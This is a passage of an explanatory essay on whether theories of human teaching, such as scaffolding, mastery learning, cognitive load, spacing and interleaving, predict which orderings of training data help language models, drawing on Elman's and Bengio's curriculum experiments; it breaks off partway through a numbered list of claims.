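# Do theories of human teaching predict which data orderings help language models?

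## How language models are trained and what data order means

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train it by feeding it text in small batches and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch, so they have to put the text in some order. Most developers shuffle it. Others arrange it deliberately, often using ideas from the classroom, such as presenting simple material before complex material, setting tasks slightly beyond what the learner can do alone, or teaching good values early. Researchers call an easy-to-hard arrangement a curriculum, borrowing both the word and the idea from education. Whether theories of human teaching predict which arrangements will work for a language model is an empirical question.

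### A single update

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. For each batch, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Moving each weight the opposite way lowers the loss on that batch. In the notation of Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, one update is

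θ_new = θ − η · g(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimisers that developers use in practice also rescale each step using a running record of earlier gradients, but the principle is the same.

Developers usually lower ("decay") the learning rate as training goes on. A high rate speeds up early learning but later keeps the weights from settling, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains. Some developers lower the rate gradually over the whole run. Others hold it high for most of the run and drop it near the end, a schedule that *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls warmup-stable-decay.

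Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the full training details. For the version with 7 billion weights, the learning rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 updates and then falls to a tenth of that (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Each update uses about 4.2 million tokens, so the main training stage of 5.93 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.4 million updates.

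### The stages of training

In that main stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied corpus, in this case web pages, academic papers, computer code and encyclopedias.

Midtraining comes next and uses the same next-token objective on better or more specialised text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as an intermediate phase that still mixes in some general text. Developers usually lower the learning rate in this phase too. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe developers refining the data and adapting the optimiser's schedule together. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. A shorter run on long documents follows. During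 midtraining, the 7-billion-weight model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, on less than 2% as much text as pretraining had used. That gain explains why people care about what comes last, but it is weak evidence about the effect of order itself, because the developers changed the data and the learning rate at the same time.

The remaining stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations and learns to predict only the assistant's side. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes answers that scored well more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats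 these stages on a small earlier Olmo model, draws 16 answers for each of 48 prompts at every step and compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. "Order" has a slightly different meaning in reinforcement learning, because developers can order only the prompts, while the answers the model learns from depend on what it can already do.

These later stages are small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's training after the base model at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

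### Why order can matter at all

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and trains on two texts. The loss on text A is lowest at w = 1, and its gradient is w − 1. The loss on text B is lowest at w = −1 and rises more steeply, with gradient 3(w + 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. Training on B and then A takes it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. Order alone changes the final weight because the first step changes the gradient used in the second. In this example, the final weight is also closer to each text's optimum when that text comes second.

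Mathematicians say that such updates do not commute. For two small steps from the same starting point, Sweeney gives the gap as

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H, the Hessian, measures how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example H is 1 for text A and 3 for text B, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−3 − 3) = −0.06, exactly the gap between −0.23 and −0.17. Because the learning rate enters squared, a rate ten times smaller shrinks the gap a hundredfold, so a decaying learning rate can itself change what an ordering does.

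The formula describes two small steps, but a training run has many. Sweeney used a refined version to predict which of two fine-tuning datasets should come first to lower the loss on a third. The prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one update on each dataset and 73.1% of the time with twenty. The fact that updates don't commute shows that order can change the result of a whole run, but not how much it does or which order is better.

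Data order may also matter in pretraining because large models generally pass over their data only once, since new text is plentiful. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that each example therefore affects training at only one point. With many passes, an example that came at a bad time would appear again. Olmo 3 is a partial exception, because its developers repeat some of the best web text up to seven times.

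The most familiar order effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites earlier learning. Researchers measure it as the rise in loss on the old material after training on the new. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026), a small network that classifies handwritten digits fell from 99% to about 16% accuracy on its first task within tens of updates on the second.

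### Why developers shuffle

Shuffling guards against these effects. A shuffled batch is a random sample of the corpus, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all the data, meaning that each step has some error but the errors have no consistent direction. The order effects of successive steps also point in random directions and largely cancel. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, presents both arguments but disagrees with the practice, arguing that researchers showed shuffling to be sufficient for learning but never the best choice.

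Some theory also favors shuffling. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with Shuffled SGD* (2023), the guaranteed speed of training can be worse with a fixed order than with shuffling, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of examples. This bounds what might happen when a model trains on the same data repeatedly, which language models mostly don't do. Still, random shuffling is the baseline that other orderings have to beat, because it is standard in deep learning and routine for large language models, according to *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (2023).

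### Five orderings of six documents

As an example, a corpus might contain six documents. Three are about cooking: a recipe for toast (C1), a recipe for sourdough (C2) and an article on the chemistry of gluten (C3). Three are about astronomy: a children's page on the Moon (A1), a magazine piece on eclipses (A2) and a paper on orbital resonance (A3). The digits show difficulty, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). The six documents can be arranged in 720 orders, and five kinds of order matter here.

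| Ordering | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | C1 A1 C2 A2 C3 A3 | Easy to hard |
| Anti-curriculum | A3 C3 A2 C2 A1 C1 | Hard to easy |
| Random order | A2 C1 C3 A1 A3 C2 | Shuffled |
| Blocking | C2 C1 C3 A3 A1 A2 | One topic at a time |
| Interleaving | C2 A3 C1 A1 C3 A2 | Topics mixed throughout |

The first two need a difficulty metric, a score that ranks the documents, which might be sentence length, word rarity, or an already trained model's loss on each document. The last two need only topic labels. The categories overlap, since the curriculum in the table also interleaves its topics, and C1 C2 C3 A1 A2 A3 runs from easy to hard within each of its two blocks. An experiment that compares those two sequences changes both the mixing of topics and the overall order of difficulty. Shuffling a corpus of billions of documents already mixes the topics thoroughly, so interleaving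 is close to what developers do by default, and blocking departs from it.

Here, "curriculum" means an ordering from easy to hard, but the literature often uses the word more loosely. Liu and colleagues note that it first meant gradually increasing difficulty or diversity and has come to mean almost any deliberate ordering. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, use "data curriculum" for the choice of datasets in each training stage.

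### Order, selection, amount and timing

Many experiments that report an effect of order also changed something else, such as selection, meaning which documents the model sees at all. If a developer drops the orbital-resonance paper because it is too hard, any improvement may come from removing it rather than from the order of the rest.

Another is amount, or how much of each source the model sees. The most common way to build a curriculum also changes the amount. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) describe it in *When Do Curricula Work?* A scoring function ranks the examples by difficulty, and a pacing function sets how many of the easiest ones are available at each point in training. With the six documents, the model might train first on C1 and A1, then on those plus C2 and A2, then on all six. By the end it has seen the toast recipe three times and the gluten article once. To separate the effects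 of amount and order, Wu and colleagues added a random-curriculum control, in which the training set grows on the same schedule but the examples enter in random order. If that control does as well as the curriculum, any improvement did not come from the easy-to-hard order.

Timing is harder to separate from order, because choosing when a source enters training is itself a coarse kind of ordering. Liu and colleagues varied both when code entered and its share of the mix, and found that the two interact. A large share works well when code enters early, but a late start needs a smaller share. Sorting a corpus also changes when each source appears. Elgaar and Amiri kept the same text samples and changed only their sequence, but sorting by word frequency still put more programming material early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web text late. A gain from that ordering could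 come from the rising difficulty or from the early programming material. Elgaar and Amiri therefore treat their results as effects of the ordering and don't claim to have isolated the effect of difficulty.

### Seed noise and fair comparison

A language model's training program starts from random weights and shuffles the data randomly. A number called the seed determines both, so training the same recipe with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. This variation is called seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that results vary across seeds even when the experimenter changes nothing else, so every claimed effect has to stand out against seed noise. The more familiar error bar, which reflects the limited number of questions in a benchmark, does not include it.

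Data order is one source of seed noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models that differed only in data order and ten that differed only in starting weights, to measure each source of noise separately. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), either source alone produces nearly as much spread in results as both together. A single shuffled run uses only one of many possible random orders, so a curriculum that beats it may have done so because that order was unusually poor.

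A fair test therefore uses the same documents the same number of times, keeps the other settings fixed and repeats each ordering with several seeds. Running the reverse order also helps, since a real benefit of going from easy to hard should shrink when the order is reversed. Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing schedules for each type of ordering. The best of 180 noisy results will look good even if no schedule has any effect, so they ran ordinary shuffled training 540 times, averaged the runs in groups of three and used the best of those 180 averages as one of their baselines.

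Few language-model experiments come close to this standard, mainly because of cost. Elgaar and Amiri ran a reverse-order control for only one of their three curricula, at a small model size, and used three seeds per ordering only for their two smallest models. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, which is too expensive to repeat several times just to compare orderings. The model's developers ran the much cheaper midtraining stage twice with different shuffles, then averaged the two sets of weights.

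### What would count as a prediction

A theory of teaching predicts the result of such an experiment only if people can use it to work out, before the runs, which ordering will do better, and the ordering helps for the reason the theory gives. The prediction has to come before the runs because, with enough orderings and benchmarks, some ordering always does better on some benchmark, and an explanation is easy to find afterwards.

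The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that easy-to-hard order improves the model's grasp of the gluten article. A teacher would say that the recipes laid the groundwork. But the article also came near the end of training, and models often retain recent material better. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by replacing the two recipes with equally easy pages about football and leaving the gluten article where it was. Much of the gain should disappear if the recipes were groundwork, but remain if recency was responsible. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants a better model, but it matters to anyone who plans to apply the teaching theory to a new case.

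There are three competing explanations of the evidence. The first is that models resemble pupils in that learning simple material first makes complex material easier to learn. The second is that a good shuffle is very hard to improve on, and that most reported gains come from noise or from changes in something other than order. The third is that order matters because of how the optimiser works. For example, results may depend on how large the optimiser's steps are when a given text appears, and on which text comes last.

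## What theories of human learning say about the order of study

Psychologists have several theories of how pupils learn, developed for different classroom problems, and they imply different orders of study. So even if language models learn as pupils do, the theories don't imply a single best order for training data.

Researchers in this field usually report an effect size (d or g). This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. At an effect size of 0.5, the average pupil in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group.

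### The zone of proximal development and scaffolding

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that teachers learn too little from testing what children can do alone. In his example, two children working alone both solve problems typical of eight-year-olds. With some help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the distance between the unaided and aided levels the zone of proximal development. The help can come from an adult or from "more capable peers", according to his definition, which is reproduced on New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*. He thought teaching should aim at abilities that are still "ripening", a word quoted in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*.

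This implies that tasks should get harder as the learner improves. The right next task depends on what that learner can do now, so this doesn't imply a fixed ranking of texts from easy to hard.

Scaffolding is the help that gets a learner through such a task. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), after watching a tutor help 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, and stepped in to simplify the task, hold the child's interest or limit frustration. In a classroom example from Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Sociocultural Theory*, a teacher uses bilingual flashcards and a video to help a pupil take part in a science lesson whose text is too hard for her. In cases like this, the teacher changes the support for a task and may not change the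 order of tasks.

The best evidence is also about support. Belland and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, found that computer-based help in science and mathematics had an average effect of 0.46. This figure compares help with no help, so it provides little evidence about which task should come first.

Vygotsky's followers still argue about what the zone of proximal development is. *ZBR and ZPD* states that almost no serious theoretical work on the concept had appeared since 2003. The familiar English text is also uncertain, since a 2017 translation, *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, differs from it on significant points. In practice, what a child can do with help depends on who helps and how much, so two teachers could find different zones for the same child.

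Anyone who applies the idea to a model therefore has to supply the missing numbers. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, train a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher" model, in stages. They take the zone to mean that difficulty should rise by at most 15% from one stage to the next, and write the rule as

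P(next stage) − P(this stage) ≤ 0.15 × P(this stage)

where P is the small model's average score on a stage's topics. A higher score means easier material, so the formula as printed limits how much easier the next stage can be and sets no limit on how much harder. It also uses only the small model's unaided score, although Vygotsky defined the zone by the difference that help makes.

### Mastery learning

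Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist, proposed mastery learning in 1968. In an ordinary class, every pupil gets about the same time on a topic, and some learn it much better than others. Bloom wanted all pupils to reach the same standard, even if some needed more time. The teacher divides the course into short units, with prerequisites first, and tests the class after each one. Pupils who fall below a threshold, commonly 80% or 90%, get extra teaching and a second test before the class moves on.

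He and colleagues also turn this into a rule. Their large model keeps writing remedial material for a stage until the small model reaches 90% of the large model's score on every topic in that stage. The rule changes how much training each topic gets as well as the order of training.

Estimates of mastery learning's effect range from very large to essentially zero. Bloom reported in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) that mastery classes scored about one standard deviation above conventional ones, which put the average pupil ahead of 84% of the comparison group. Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns reviewed 108 studies in *Effectiveness of Mastery Learning Programs* (1990) and found an average effect about half that size. Robert Slavin included only studies that met stricter criteria in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered* (1987), and found essentially no effect on standardized tests and a moderate one on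 the experimenters' own tests.

Much of the disagreement is about which test is fair. A test written by the experimenter may closely match what the mastery class practised, which makes the method look better than it is. Defenders of the method reply that a standardized test covers a lot of material that neither class studied, so it can hide a real gain.

Both sides' evidence is weak on the question of order because the mastery class and the comparison class normally take the units in the same sequence. The classes differ in testing, correction and often total time. At most, these studies show that it helps to make sure pupils have learned one unit before they start the next. Part of the benefit may also come from allowing for pupils who learn at different speeds, which wouldn't carry over to a training run because it has only one learner.

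### Cognitive load and the expertise reversal effect

Cognitive load theory gives the most direct reason for putting simple material first. John Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist, developed it in the 1980s from a limit of human memory. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for only about four new items at once, by common estimates. Long-term memory has no such limit, and it stores familiar combinations as single units called schemas. An experienced cook reads "make a roux" as one step, while a beginner has to keep track of the fat, the flour, the heat and the stirring.

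On this theory, material is hard when a learner must hold many interacting parts in mind at once. A teacher can make it easier by teaching the parts separately and combining them once each has become a schema. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller tested this in *Assimilating Complex Information* (2002) with trade apprentices learning electrical safety tests. Some studied the steps in isolation and then the full procedure, while others studied the full procedure both times. Starting with the isolated steps helped beginners but not apprentices who already knew more about the subject.

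Beginners learn more from worked examples, which show every step of a solution, than from solving problems themselves. As they gain knowledge, this advantage shrinks and can reverse, because explanations of what they already know take up attention without adding anything. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller described this pattern in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003). In a meta-analysis, *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025), Tetzlaff and colleagues found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and that knowledgeable learners did better with less, by about 0.4.

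So cognitive load theory recommends teaching isolated parts before combinations and moving from full support to none. Its critics object mainly to how researchers measure load, usually by asking learners how much effort they made. Ton de Jong (2010), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Educational Research, and Instructional Design*, argued that researchers can too easily explain any result afterwards by deciding which kind of load must have been high.

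### Spacing

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork observe that practice that goes smoothly often produces little lasting learning. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), they recommend "desirable difficulties", which slow progress during practice but improve later retention or transfer to new problems. Two of these concern order. Interleaving mixes different topics or types of problem, and spacing spreads study of the same material over time.

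The Bjorks explain these effects with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and storage strength is how firmly it is connected to other things the person knows. Performance during practice depends only on retrieval strength. Studying something adds less storage strength the easier it already is to recall. Bjork and Bjork (2020) describe this as the new part of their theory in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*. It means that some forgetting between sessions makes the next session more useful.

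Spacing has some of the strongest evidence in the psychology of learning. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on remembering words, facts and passages. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study (study without a break). Spacing did not improve recall in only 12 of the comparisons.

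The best gap between study sessions depends on when the test comes. For tests two to 28 days after the last session, lengthening the gap by one day raised recall by about 10 percentage points on average, while lengthening it by more than that added only 3.5 points. For tests more than a month away, the largest gains came from lengthening the gap by two to 28 days, and lengthening it further gave no gain. *Optimizing Distributed Practice*, a later study, also found that scores rose steeply as the gap grew and then slowly fell. The best gap improved final recall by up to 150%.

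This evidence covers a narrower range than its reputation suggests. Four-fifths of the differences that Cepeda and colleagues used to compare gap lengths came from tests given within a day. They also cite a 1996 review by Moss, in which spacing helped in more than 80% of studies of verbal information and of motor skills, but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as mathematical computation. In some well-known experiments, people restudied until they had everything right. Those with longer gaps had forgotten more and so practiced more, which means these experiments don't separate the effect of spacing from the effect of extra practice.

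### Interleaving

Interleaving spaces each topic automatically, and it may also help by making pupils practise choosing a method. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, give the example of a bug that crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, and ask how far it is from where it started. The answer needs Pythagoras' theorem, but the problem doesn't mention a triangle. A pupil who meets it in a block of Pythagoras problems already knows which method to use. In a mixed set, as in an exam, the pupil has to work out the method from the problem itself.

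In the best-known experiment, by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007), college students learned formulas for the volumes of unfamiliar solids and then practised them either one solid at a time (blocked) or in a mixed order. The blocked group did substantially better during practice (Glessmer 2015), but a week later it solved 20% of new problems and the mixed group solved 63%.

Interleaved practice also led to higher scores in a large classroom trial. Rohrer and colleagues randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to mostly blocked or mostly interleaved worksheets containing the same problems. On an unannounced test a month after a shared review, the interleaved classes scored 61% and the blocked classes 38%. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, lists the effect size as 0.83.

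A broader replication has so far found a much smaller effect. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reported preliminary results in 2026 from 813 pupils in 51 classes across eight school districts. Pupils worked on a digital platform for a full year and took the test four weeks after the last assignment. Pupils whose practice was interleaved scored higher, but the effect was 0.18, just short of statistical significance. These results cover two of three planned groups of pupils, so the figure may change, but it is still a better guide than 0.83 to what interleaving does across many schools.

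Interleaving does not help with everything. In *Similarity Matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, Brunmair and Richter found an average effect of 0.42, but it varied widely with the material:

| Material | Effect of interleaving (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings by different artists | 0.67 |
| Photographs, such as birds | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Explanatory texts | No significant effect |
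| Words | −0.39 (blocking better) |

Of these, texts and words are the most like a language model's training data, and interleaving has the least support for them. But the negative result for words comes from only a few studies, on tasks such as learning French pronunciation rules, and may be due to those tasks rather than to words themselves. The overall average may also be too high. It fell to 0.29 when Brunmair and Richter corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, although differences between materials could have distorted that correction.

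According to the attentional bias framework, one theory of the variation, people notice differences when neighbouring examples come from different categories and similarities when they come from the same one. Interleaving should therefore help most when categories are easy to confuse, such as paintings by two artists with similar styles. The meta-analysis supports this prediction, since the effect was larger when the categories were more alike. The effect was also larger when the examples within a category varied more, which Brunmair and Richter count as further support. But by their own description of the framework, blocking should help when a category's examples look very different, because the learner has to find what they share. The evidence is therefore good for the framework's prediction about similarity between categories but mixed for the rest of the theory.

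Interleaving seems to help partly because learners can directly contrast neighbouring items. Its effect was large (0.73) when one item followed another immediately, but small and non-significant (0.22) when 10 to 30 seconds separated them. If forgetting were the whole explanation, the extra delay should not have reduced the effect.

### Which features of pupils have counterparts in weight training

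Each theory's explanation for its predictions relies on some feature of human learners, so the explanation can apply to a language model only if the model's training has a similar feature.

Small working memory has the weakest counterpart in language model training. The training program computes the gradient for all the text in a batch, and a hard document doesn't take up room that an easier one needs. A model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, but that stretch is usually thousands of words long, and putting easy documents first doesn't lengthen it. The linguist Elissa Newport and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman argued that limited memory can help learners by making them start with small pieces of language, which is a different reason for expecting easy-first order to help.

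Human forgetting has a partial counterpart in language models. A model forgets through updates on other text and loses nothing while training pauses, so a developer who wants to space a topic must count the updates between its appearances, not the days. Something like the Bjorks' rule also applies, because text that the model has come to predict badly has a high loss and usually produces a larger update. But the larger update may not last longer, and in people the lasting effect is the whole benefit. Because most documents appear only once in pretraining, developers can mainly space topics or facts that many documents share.

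Prior knowledge has the clearest counterpart in language model training, since every gradient depends on the weights that earlier training produced. Easy text could therefore prepare a model for hard text, but this dependence doesn't show that it does.

Motivation has no counterpart in model training. Pupils who get frustrated or bored may stop trying, and the Bjorks admit in their 2020 essay that they had neglected this. A training program applies the next update regardless. The common argument for starting pupils on easy work so they don't give up therefore doesn't apply to models. Neither does the common objection that pupils dislike mixed practice because it feels less effective.

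The table gives the prediction that follows from each theory if its mechanism carries over.

| Theory | Feature of human learners it relies on | Counterpart in weight training | Ordering it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone of proximal development and scaffolding | Current ability, help from others, tolerance of frustration | Partial: developers can measure ability, but pretraining has no separate helper and a model has no motivation | Tasks slightly beyond what the model can do unaided, chosen again as it improves |
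| Mastery learning | Prior knowledge, different speeds within a class, motivation from success | Partial: later updates depend on earlier ones, but there is one learner and no motivation | Prerequisites first, with a test before each new stage |
| Cognitive load theory | Small working memory | Weak: hard text doesn't crowd out easy text | Isolated parts, then combinations |
| Expertise reversal effect | Prior knowledge stored as schemas | Partial: weights store earlier learning, but repeated explanations don't use up scarce attention | Fully explained examples early, problems without explanations later |
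| Spacing | Forgetting between sessions | Partial: updates on other text cause forgetting, but time doesn't | Repeats of the same material spread out, with wider gaps for longer retention |
| Interleaving | Attention to contrasts between neighbouring items | Unclear: one update averages over many documents | Topics mixed, especially ones that are easy to confuse |

### Where the predictions conflict

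Some of these predictions are compatible. The curriculum order of the six cooking and astronomy texts, C1 A1 C2 A2 C3 A3, is consistent with mastery learning, cognitive load theory and mixed practice. The attentional bias framework would predict little benefit from mixing these two topics because they are easy to tell apart, so two similar programming languages would be a better test.

Other predictions contradict each other. Mastery learning keeps pupils on one unit until they score highly, and treats the score as a sign that they are ready to move on. The Bjorks argue that a high score during blocked practice may show only that the material is fresh in memory, which is also when more practice adds least. Cognitive load theory recommends separating the parts of a difficult subject so that they don't compete for attention, whereas interleaving puts similar things side by side because the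 competition makes learners notice how they differ.

If training on randomly shuffled data works as well as an easy-to-hard curriculum, the result counts against applying cognitive load theory to models. But advocates of mixed practice would roughly expect it, since shuffling interleaves the topics. Theories of human teaching therefore make no single prediction about training order, and a researcher who appeals to them has to say which one they mean.

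The usual way to reconcile the theories is to say the right order depends on how much the learner already knows. Bjork and Bjork say that a difficulty is not desirable if the learner lacks the background to overcome it. Rohrer and Hartwig describe blocked practice as scaffolding that is useful when pupils first meet an idea, and suggest that weaker pupils may need more of it before they move to mixed problems. This is sensible advice for a teacher, who can watch a class and adjust the order.

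The combined theory is too flexible to predict results for models unless someone says in advance when the switch to mixed practice should come. Its supporters can explain a win for a curriculum by saying that the model was still a beginner, and a win for shuffling by saying that it was ready for mixed practice. Rohrer and Hartwig give no general switch point even for pupils, because the best mixture depends on the material and on how proficient the pupils are. To test the theory on a model, a researcher would have to choose a switch point before the runs, such as a particular loss on the easy texts, and then check whether switching there beats switching earlier or later.

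## The case for teaching models from simple to complex

The idea that a network should start with simple material is decades older than large language models. Researchers usually trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who in the early 1990s trained a network with about 7,000 weights to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The network learned the language only when Elman made the early part of training easier.

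### Elman's network

Linguists had long doubted that children could learn a grammar just from hearing correct sentences, and many concluded that some of it must be innate. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) suggested that being young might help children learn grammar.

Elman wrote a grammar with about two dozen words that produced sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict the next word, a learner has to know whether the subject is singular or plural, which verbs take an object, and which clause the word belongs to. Relative clauses ("who chase dogs") make this hard because they separate a subject from its verb. Elman gave each word an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a plural.

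The network was recurrent, so it read one word at a time and received its previous internal state as extra input. That state was its only memory of the sentence so far. When Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences, it failed. It sometimes matched a main verb to its subject across several clauses but got a nearer pair wrong, predicting "the girl chase". The network failed again when he repeated the experiment with other starting weights, designs and settings.

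Elman then split training into five phases of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This time the network learned the grammar and predicted the next word well in new sentences. Its predictions matched the true frequencies of the next word with an average score of 0.852, where 1 is perfect.

Elman pointed out that children do not learn this way. Adults simplify their speech somewhat, but children hear complex sentences from the beginning. The child changes instead, as memory and attention grow. He therefore ran a second simulation that used the full language throughout but erased the network's memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this window in stages and finally stopped erasing. The first phase needed 12 passes instead of five, but the final result was as good as when the network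 saw simple sentences first.

Elman argues that long-range dependencies in the full language make a few basic distinctions harder to learn. From simple sentences, the network can learn which words are nouns, which are plural and which verbs take objects, without having to connect words that are far apart. Once it represents these distinctions, it can build on them to learn relative clauses. A short memory has the same effect, because the network can use only short stretches of text.

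Early training has extra influence because the network gets harder to change. For a weight leading into an output unit, the update is

Δw = η · f′(net) · error · a

where a is the activity of the unit that sends the signal and f′(net) is the slope of the receiving unit's response curve. In Elman's network the slope is 0.25 when a unit is half active but only about 0.01 when it is 99% active, so the same error then moves the weight about 25 times less. Training tends to push units towards these extremes. Current language models mostly use units whose response doesn't flatten at both ends, so this cause of rigidity is probably weaker in them.

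Rigidity can also make simple-first training fail. In Elman's example, a network has to output 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If the trainer holds back the case where both inputs are 1, the other three cases fit a simpler rule, "output 1 if either input is 1". The network learns that rule and typically can't learn the correct one when the last case is added. Starting small therefore helps only if the rules the network learns from simple examples also hold for complex ones.

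### "Less is more" in children

The linguist Elissa Newport had reached a similar idea by studying people, including deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language. People who start a language in early childhood learn it better than people who start later, and Newport considered whether this is because other mental abilities grow with age. In her account, an adult can memorise a long phrase whole, but a child with a smaller memory remembers only a few pieces and so has fewer possible pairings of form and meaning to sort through. As Elman describes Newport's evidence, late learners tend to use fixed forms that they haven't broken into parts, while young native learners more often leave parts out.

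*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* distinguishes Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, which is about limits inside the learner, from starting small, which is about simpler input. Each of Elman's two simulations corresponds to one of these ideas. Newport's hypothesis now looks weak. *More is more in language learning*, a 2019 review by Brooks and Kempe, found little or no evidence that limited capacity helps and ample evidence that greater capacity does. That is a problem for the human side of the analogy, but it leaves open whether simpler input helps a model.

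### Curricula as a way of smoothing the problem

Elman's account is about one network and one language. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) made a more general argument in *Curriculum Learning*, which gave the practice its usual name in machine learning.

The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with a location for every setting of the weights and a height for the loss there. Training moves downhill and can settle in a hollow that isn't the lowest point. A continuation method first minimises a smoothed version of the landscape, in which the small hollows are gone, and then restores the detail gradually while following the low point as it moves. Bengio and colleagues proposed that easy examples can do the smoothing. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on the distribution

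Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

where P(z) is how common example z is in the full data and W_λ(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. At the last stage every weight is 1. A sequence counts as a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the mixture keeps getting more diverse.

Under this definition, the easy examples stay in the training data throughout, so a schedule that keeps adding harder documents to the easy ones qualifies. Reading the six cooking and astronomy documents once, in the order C1 A1 C2 A2 C3 A3, doesn't qualify, because the model ends on the hardest documents alone. Neither does Elman's first schedule, because its last phase had no simple sentences.

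The argument makes a benefit plausible but doesn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that continuation methods don't guarantee the best solution. The loss on easy examples also may not be a smoothed version of the full loss. In Elman's two-input example, the easy cases lead to the wrong low point in the loss. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) proved that an ideal curriculum doesn't move the lowest point under mild conditions, but a practical difficulty metric may be far from ideal.

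In one of their experiments, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify small grey images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training lasted up to 256 passes, and they switched from the easy set to the general one after 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 passes, with 20 seeds for each. Switching after 128 passes gave the lowest error.

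The curriculum networks had seen two sets of images and the baseline only one, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum. But that network was still training partly on squares and circles at the end, while the curriculum network finished on general shapes, like those in the test. Some of the gain could therefore come from ending on test-like data. Training a network on the mixture first and then on general shapes would have separated this effect from the benefit of starting with simple shapes.

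The other main experiment used a language model that scored the last word of five-word windows from Wikipedia. In the first pass, it trained on the 270 million windows, out of 631 million, that contained only the 5,000 most common words. Each later pass added 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The curriculum model was behind a model trained on all the windows at first, but overtook it after about a billion updates. At the end, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th out of 20,000.

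This was a small but statistically significant gain. Bengio and colleagues repeated the shapes runs with different seeds, but do not report doing so for the language model. The curriculum also changed how much of each kind of text the model saw, because windows of common words appeared in every pass, while those with the rarest words appeared only from the fourth.

### The argument in three steps

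Elman's account and the continuation argument both rely on the same three claims:

1. What a model learns early has a lasting effect on how it represents later material.
2. Simple examples produce better early representations than a random sample does.
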